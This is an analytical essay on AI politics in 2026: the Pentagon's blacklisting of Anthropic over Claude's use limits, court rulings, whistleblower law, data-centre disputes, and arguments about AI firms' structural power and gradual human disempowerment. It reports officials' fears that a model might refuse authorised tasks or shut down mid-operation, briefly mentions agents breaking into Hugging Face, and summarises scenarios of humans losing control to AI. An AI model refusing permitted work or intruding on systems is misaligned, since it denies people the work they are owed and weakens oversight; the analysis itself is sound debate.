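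Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons decisions in which a mistake could kill the wrong people. Its chief executive says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that the company offered to help make such systems more reliable, but the department did not accept.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Ball told Mounk that the government normally needs a warrant to tap a phone, but it can often buy personal data from commercial companies, and analysing that data does not count as surveillance under the relevant laws. Until recently, following an ordinary family this way would have wasted an analyst's time. With AI agents, the government could have the equivalent of millions of analysts at almost no cost. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore permit much more than it seems to.

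The government's best argument is about who should decide how the military uses AI. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, says a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike a president, Amodei can't be voted out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic had suggested officers would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a role in operational decisions.

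This was an argument for buying from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

### From a contract dispute to a ban

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the new terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that it is too important to do without.

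Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and announced the government-wide ban. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "effective altruism" and announced the designation. Congress had created this power to keep hostile suppliers from sabotaging military systems. Mounk compares the designation to the treatment of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Anthropic said the government had never applied the label to an American firm.

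The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude the day after Trump's post, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove Claude from its website. Congress had set up both as independent agencies, yet they were already following an instruction from social media four months before the *Slaughter* ruling.

Hegseth's order to contractors threatened Anthropic more than the loss of the Pentagon's business did, because it covered work unrelated to the military. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, a small fraction of its revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and the company told the court it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

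### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Lin suspended the bans in March and, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the two social media posts. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But the company has no access to a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

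The memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, writing "I think we are very close here". Her ruling still allowed the department to stop buying Claude.

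On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the 2018 law (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also took seriously the prospect that an overly constrained model could shut down in the middle of an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

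Much of the ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. Her reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a company that states its limits openly in a contract is not deceiving anyone.

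The two courts interpreted different laws, and only the 2010 law, not the 2018 one, refers to an "adversary", so both courts could be right about what counts as a supply chain risk. But they also disagreed about free speech. The appeals court thought the government had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had also questioned the retaliation claim in March.

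Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's view, because he demanded that Anthropic accept his terms and did not ask it to stop talking. The breadth of the ban supports Lin's view, because a department that only wanted better terms had no reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in the contractor's payroll office. Whichever view is right, other suppliers will probably conclude that they can lose far more than the contract if they refuse this government.

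### Rivals take the work

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the deal included similar limits on surveillance and weapons. Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", and that the government disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. He apologised after the memo leaked.

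By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent reported that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work off Anthropic's models (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 20 October, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline (Qué!, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*, 2026).

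Anthropic's rivals took its business, but much of the industry opposed the designation. Trade associations representing many of the largest technology companies, including some of Anthropic's competitors, filed a brief supporting it (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a brief joined by the libertarian Cato Institute. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, Calvert (2026) of the conservative American Enterprise Institute criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations and attacking companies online.

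The administration was divided. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic", and a day later Michael replied that the supply-chain-risk label still applied (Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). Since April, officials had also been discussing how to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model for cybersecurity.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling blocked the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, 2026). Later that month, Vincent (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials had supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". In *The D.C. Circuit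 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

Anthropic was growing fast enough to survive comfortably, but a start-up that depended on defence contractors might have run out of money before a judge ruled.

### What employees may say

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. The company then released most former employees from the promise and said it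 had never taken back anyone's shares.

Employees still have to keep company secrets, and ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in a June 2024 letter that many of the risks they worried about were not illegal. For example, a developer could train a dangerous model carelessly without breaking any law.

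California's SB 53 partly fixes this. It forbids developers to punish employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also let employees report concerns internally and anonymously, and must keep the person who reported informed about what happens. But the law covers only employees whose job includes managing serious safety risks, so it might not protect an engineer who came across a problem by accident.

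Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, proposed broader federal protection in May 2025 with bipartisan support. His AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors as well as employees and bar companies from making them sign away their rights. Neither law would do much to protect someone who went to the newspapers first, as Gofman and Tamplin in effect did when they campaigned against federal radiation limits.

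### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin's group, Encode, was campaigning for SB 53, a California AI bill. He said the company wanted his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

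OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups. That was a fair question, since a rival with billions of dollars could easily pay others to attack the company, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not look good and that saying so might put his career at risk.

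A subpoena costs a large company little, but a nonprofit with a few staff has to hire a lawyer and search its files. The head of the Midas Project also said insurers had turned the group down because of the dispute. But the subpoenas did not silence the groups. Encode objected, Calvin did not hand over the messages about the bill, and SB 53 became law that September.

### Who funds the critics?

David Sacks thinks it is the safety movement that has too much influence. In October 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the spread of state AI laws. On this view, frightening the public leads to rules that are too expensive for start-ups but not for established companies.

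Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety research and advocacy. Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Politico reported in 2023 that the organization had helped pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Safety groups can outspend the industry when they concentrate on one fight, as they did after Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores.

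Safety groups reply that they are small next to the companies they criticise. The technology industry's lobbying budget supports this, though much of the money has little to do with AI. Anthropic also points out that SB 53's main duties fall on large companies, not start-ups. It is unlikely that Anthropic has captured the government, since the Pentagon blacklisted it.

Sacks is right that the movement is an organised interest with rich backers. People should know who funds its warnings, and they should also know about his own investments. But a donor's motives don't show whether a warning is correct. For example, the agents broke into Hugging Face regardless of who was funding AI safety research.

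### Residents and local officials

Opponents of data centres have mostly faced pressure from developers and local authorities. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data centre planned for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled in October and let the project proceed. Developers often bring such suits over housing and shops too. But a small township may decide that even a good chance of winning doesn't justify the legal bills.

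Secrecy can hurt opponents more than lawsuits do. Companies often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a site. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, researchers at the University of Mary Washington found such agreements in most of the localities they studied. Companies have good reason to hide their plans from competitors and from landowners who might raise their prices. But residents may then find out only shortly before the vote who wants to build and how much water and power the project needs.

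In December 2025 police in Port Washington, Wisconsin, arrested three people at a council meeting about a data centre. The three were arrested for their conduct at the meeting, not for opposing the project, and such arrests are uncommon. The movement against data centres has kept growing despite this pressure, as the local votes of November 2026 showed.

### Narrowing debate without censorship

A political order can limit debate without punishing anyone. People who want money, jobs or access learn which ideas the dominant coalition considers realistic and work on those. Other ideas get fewer experts, fewer trials and less money, so they become harder to carry out. Eventually a sensible person can reject them as unworkable without having been threatened or bribed. Brooksley Born remained free to ask questions about derivatives, but her fellow regulators treated the questions themselves as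 a danger to the market.

In AI, this is most visible in military contracts. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. Officials under two presidents had worked under the limits for about twenty months. If every remaining supplier accepts "any lawful use", a future official who proposes a limit on surveillance will have no current contract to cite, and the request may seem strange.

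Research also depends heavily on the industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that roughly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Companies also own the most advanced models and decide which outsiders may study them closely. This dependence gives researchers a reason to be careful about what they say, but it does not show that they have kept quiet. METR, for example, bluntly criticised Anthropic's risk report while relying on the company for access.

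National political debate shows little sign of narrowing so far. Catholic theologians, 149 former judges and retired military officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic, while AFPI filed the only brief supporting the government at the appeals court. Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI policy, attacked the designation within days. Candidates won in November after promising to restrict data centres. Senators were also discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, which few politicians had treated as realistic when Newsom vetoed a much milder bill in 2024.

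## After 2026: could an AI-centred order last without broad popular support?

The AI coalition came out of the 2026 elections with plenty of money and few loyal voters. Earlier coalitions could not have governed like that for long. Republicans after the Civil War needed the votes of Union veterans, and New Dealers needed industrial workers, who could also shut down a steel mill. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, found that governments taxed the wealthy most heavily around the two world wars, when they were also conscripting millions of ordinary men. Some writers on AI think that such bargains held because rulers needed people's work, taxes and willingness to fight, and that AI could end this need.

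AI firms might also keep favourable policies because politicians sometimes protect an unpopular industry when they expect the economy to suffer otherwise.

### Influence without lobbying

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of this kind of influence, now usually called structural power, in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private owners decide whether to build a factory, where to put it and how many people to hire. A government can forbid an investment but can't normally order one. If owners expect poor returns, they invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the politicians in office. Politicians know this, so they try to keep businesses confident even if no company has threatened or paid them. Lindblom called this the "privileged position of business". As The New York Review of Books pointed out, this explains why officials favour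 business even when few of them come from a business background.

*Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's idea to Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a poor German state of 2.5 million people. Elon Musk met the state's leaders repeatedly, and they let Tesla build on provisional permits while environmental reviews continued. But residents used those reviews and the courts to challenge the project. Tesla opened the factory in March 2022, eight months after it had planned to start production.

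Critics thought Lindblom had overstated the power of business. Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business* (2016) traces this objection from the political scientist David Vogel to more recent writers such as Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke. Vogel noted that American companies lost many fights over regulation around 1970, although the economy needed their investment as much as ever. Culpepper and Reinke compared the American and British bank rescues of 2008. The US government could press even healthy banks to take public money because they earned most of their income in America and would have to keep dealing with American regulators. HSBC could refuse the British government because it earned most of its income outside Britain. A company's structural power over a country therefore depends partly on how much the company needs that country.

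It is also hard to measure. In *The Political Power of Firms*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) added up what the largest American companies put into politics in 2015–16, including lobbying, donations, political connections and the votes of their employees. The total averaged only about 0.05 per cent of revenue, but they warn that it leaves out successful threats that companies never had to carry out. Structural power leaves even less of a record, because a politician may give way before anyone makes a threat. It is at least possible to estimate how much the country would lose if AI investment stopped.

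### How much the economy depends on AI

American companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or roughly 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and their equipment. Jason Furman, formerly Barack Obama's chief economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate that this construction boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to production abroad.

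The rise in share prices matters about as much as the construction, because people who feel richer spend more. Counting both, Furman finds that the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. If both the construction and the share gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would be painful but would not look like a recession. Furman cautions that these estimates come from a single model.

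His estimate is much lower than a figure widely quoted a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, but that figure did not subtract imports. Furman also said at the time that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half the lost growth. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that AI spending in 2025 boosted demand enormously but contributed less to GDP growth.

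The boom also hurts some businesses. It raises interest rates, which makes homes more expensive to build. Spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell 13 per cent over the past year, and factory construction fell 22 per cent. Furman doesn't blame AI for all of this, but warehouse builders have less reason than chipmakers to defend the AI programme.

Household savings are more exposed. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, considers what would happen if share prices fell from about 40 times company earnings to 30. Households would lose roughly $10 trillion. If they cut their spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost,

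$10 trillion × 0.02 = $200 billion,

or about 0.65 per cent of GDP. More than half of American families own some shares, mostly through retirement accounts, but the richest tenth own close to nine-tenths of the total. A crash would therefore worry a lot of voters while taking most of the money from a few.

AI shares fell in autumn 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record. According to Reuters, investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. The last worry is close to what Lindblom described, since investors were reacting to how people had voted. If Democrats who had promised to limit data centres abandoned that promise in 2027 and gave the market as their reason, that would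 be evidence of structural power.

Their incentive to do so may grow. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railroad boom. Five big technology companies were on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, exceeding the cash from their operations for the first time. They increasingly rely on leases and borrowed money, so losses could reach lenders who don't think of themselves as AI investors. If that happened, a government might rescue the industry for the same reason it rescued banks in 2008, whatever voters thought.

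Electricity companies are making long commitments too. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the industry to complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. If that capacity ran constantly, it would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as all American homes use now. Utilities that built power stations to meet this demand would need the data centres to keep buying electricity.

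The government's operations depend on AI more than on any one developer. The Pentagon took nearly eight months to stop using Anthropic's Claude, but found other suppliers. Theine and Bettin (2026) argue in *Becoming a State Project* that governments are beginning to treat the survival and dominance of particular AI firms as their own goal. This describes the public stake in Intel but not the ban on Claude.

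The economy now depends on AI enough that any government would listen to the industry, but the estimates do not suggest that a president who slowed the industry down would cause a disaster.

### Policies that create their own defenders

A policy can also gain supporters after a government adopts it. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics", and scholars now call this policy feedback. Social Security is the usual example. Andrea Louise Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) describes how pensions gave older Americans money, free time and benefits to protect. Once among the least politically active age groups, they became the most active. Eisenhower kept the programme partly because he feared the voters.

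The AI programme could win defenders in a similar way. Defence contractors would want to keep their AI contracts, electricians would want the next construction job, and utilities would want to earn a return on new power lines. But such interests don't always save a policy. President Biden's 2022 climate law gave tax credits to clean-energy projects, and most of the investment went to districts with Republican members of Congress. In August 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders to keep some of the credits. The following July, nearly every House Republican voted for a law that ended many of them early. The factories were new and had few employees, and the party was strongly hostile to the climate law.

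Data centres have the same weakness. Suppose a company builds a 200-megawatt campus in a county with 60,000 people, 24,000 households and 40,000 voters. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of such a campus at about $8.2 billion, one-third of it for buildings and power equipment. The other figures here are assumptions. The county taxes the buildings and power equipment at 0.6 per cent a year but exempts the computers, as many states do. The campus supports 400 permanent jobs, including guards and repair crews, and each job matters to two voters. Electricity bills rise by $10 a month.

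| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax | $8.2 billion × 1/3 × 0.6% | $16.4 million a year |
| Tax revenue per household | $16.4 million ÷ 24,000 | $683 a year |
| Voters with a job at stake | 400 × 2 | 800, or 2% of voters |
| Higher electricity bills | 24,000 × $10 × 12 | $2.9 million a year |

The county gains more than five times what its households lose. Even so, only one voter in fifty has a job at stake, and everyone gets a higher electricity bill. Most residents will notice the tax revenue only if the county does something visible with it, such as taking $500 off each household's property tax and telling them why. If the county had waived half the tax to attract the company, it would have less to spend on winning residents over.

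The company also loses some bargaining power once it builds. Until then it can go to another county, but afterwards it has $2.7 billion in buildings and power equipment that it can't move, so officials can ask for more. The economist Raymond Vernon called this an "obsolescing bargain" when he studied mines and oilfields. A data centre's owner keeps some leverage because the chips need replacing every few years and it could decide not to replace them. By then the county may have hired teachers with the tax money. Loudoun County in Virginia relies heavily on taxes from data centres, yet in March 2025 its supervisors began requiring a public hearing before developers can build them in some areas.

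### The intelligence curse

Structural power and policy feedback both assume an economy that needs workers and a government that needs votes. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do nearly all work. They compare advanced AI to oil in countries whose governments depend on oil revenue.

The argument begins with why governments and companies invest in ordinary people. Schools, roads and fair courts make people more productive, which raises tax revenue and profits. People can also threaten those in power by voting or revolting. If AI became better and cheaper than people at most jobs, companies would stop hiring, income would move from wages to the owners of AI systems, and the government would collect most of its taxes from a few firms. Educating a child would no longer bring in revenue, so the government would have less reason to pay for it.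 People without wages couldn't strike and would have little money to spend on politics. If AI also ran the police and the army, revolt would become much harder.

An AI-centred order of this kind could collect taxes even if it neglected most people, so it would not depend on people believing that AI had improved their lives.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people can vote and can shop elsewhere, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could gradually weaken both kinds of influence. A company that kept a human manager would lose business to a faster rival that didn't, and a country that refused to automate its army might fear one that had. Firms enriched by AI could then lobby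 for laws that favoured further automation. All this could happen without anyone planning a coup and without the AI systems being hostile. In Drago and Laine's account, a small group of people probably stays in charge for some time, whereas in this one even the firms' owners could eventually lose control.

Both arguments depend on AI replacing people across most of the economy and the state. Drago and Laine's argument also requires governments to neglect people who stop being profitable, even where those people can vote. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires competition so strong that societies can't stop the process even after they see where it leads.

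### What oil and work suggest

Oil has had different effects in different countries. Drago and Laine themselves cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and neither was a democracy. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers who feared a revolt had a reason to share the money.

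Democracies have handled oil wealth better. Norway was one long before it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic avoided the damage. However, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over more than a century and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. On this evidence, the United States has a fair chance of avoiding the resource curse if its elections and courts still work when the AI money arrives.

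Drago and Laine reply that Norway still needed Norwegians to work, and that oil runs out while AI keeps improving. This is a fair point, because every oil state so far has needed human soldiers and officials. It also means that we can't learn much about a fully automated country from the resource curse.

Retired Americans may be a better guide to whether votes are enough. Most have no job to strike from, and the army won't draft them, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. The example is imperfect, since younger workers pay for Social Security and expect to use it one day. But it weakens the claim that a democracy neglects anyone who no longer produces much.

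Current data are far from the conditions either argument requires. Individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and corporate taxes only about a tenth. Drago and Laine suggest watching this balance. For comparison, oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found small and mixed effects on employment. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

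Young workers may be an exception. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. But a gap among young workers in some occupations is very far from an economy without workers.

### Slow institutions, cheap models and strong governments

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will adapt much more slowly. AI may find promising drugs sooner, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also think established institutions provide stability but need serious reform. An earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly without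 acting like a separate species. In the institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi argue that even human-level AI is no reason to expect a bureaucracy without humans.

Slow adoption gives voters time to respond, but it doesn't show how far adoption will eventually go. A hospital may still automate its offices, even if that takes fifteen years.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more directly to *Gradual Disempowerment*. That paper describes a scenario in which each loss of human influence leads to the next and hardly anyone organises to stop it. Jedlička thinks this leaves out conflict, through which societies have often changed the course of a technology. The local votes against data centres in 2026 support him, since people mobilised while AI's effect on jobs was still small. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that protest works only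 while people have some leverage, and they expect AI to take that leverage away. If both are right, the rules that people win in the next few years matter more than those they demand later.

Competition could also prevent the curse. Oil makes a government rich because it sells for far more than it costs to pump. If several firms sell AI of similar quality, prices fall and most of the benefit goes to customers. Models that anyone can download make it even harder to keep prices high. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks. But a downloaded model still needs chips and electricity, so profits might move to the companies that own those. Theine and Bettin expect the high cost of AI development to leave only a few large firms.

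Governments also have a lot of power over AI firms. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists antitrust cases, export controls, safety tests and control over access to chips and the electricity grid. Companies can respond by threatening to relocate, or by making a government dependent on systems that only the companies understand. In the United States the government still looks stronger, as Anthropic found when it refused the Pentagon's terms. This is reassuring about a corporate takeover but not about the danger to citizens, because a president who could command both the AI firms and an automated army would need the cooperation of fewer people than any previous president.

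### Giving voters a share

An AI-centred order would be much safer from its opponents if many people gained from it and knew it. AI firms are unlikely to spread those gains through mass employment. Kabaservice points out that Ford employed about three in every 2,000 Americans in 1925 and paid them well. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, or about three for every 200,000 Americans.

Several people have proposed payments instead. Sam Altman suggested in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that large companies give 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, in shares, to a fund for all adult citizens, with a matching tax on land. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that the government might take about 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. Bernie Sanders, who is much more hostile to the industry, has called for a tax on large companies that replace workers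 with machines, and a 32-hour working week with no cut in pay.

The amounts differ enormously. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic has revenue of $68 billion a year. Three per cent of that, shared among about 267 million adults, gives

$68 billion × 0.03 ÷ 267 million ≈ $7.60 each per year.

By contrast, a 2.5 per cent levy on companies worth $20 trillion would raise $500 billion, or nearly $1,900 per adult, though mostly in shares whose price would fall if everyone sold at once. Such a levy could matter to voters now, but investors would fight it. Few voters would care about a tax on AI revenue until the industry was much larger.

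The US government has already taken a small step towards shared ownership. Trump's 2025 budget law puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028 and invests it in funds that hold American shares. These children will own a little of the AI industry, but they won't be old enough to vote until the 2040s.

Alaska shows how strongly people can come to defend such a payment. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half in 2016 and abandoned his campaign for re-election two years later. Mike Dunleavy won that election after promising to restore the full amount, but legislators have since approved much less than he wanted.

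Cheaper services might reach people sooner. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, rejects the idea that the boom benefits only oligarchs and notes that people gained a great deal from online shopping and fast internet access. But customers rarely credit a political party for a cheap product. Governments of both parties sued Google even though millions of people used it every day. Drago and Laine would go further and develop technology that keeps people economically useful, because a government could stop paying a dividend.

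How a government funded the dividend would also affect safety oversight. If the money came from shares in a few AI developers, a regulator who delayed a dangerous model would also cut every voter's income. Norway invests its oil fund in thousands of companies abroad, so Norwegians can restrict drilling without losing most of their savings. An American fund with shares in companies across many industries would likewise leave voters freer to support strict rules for AI.
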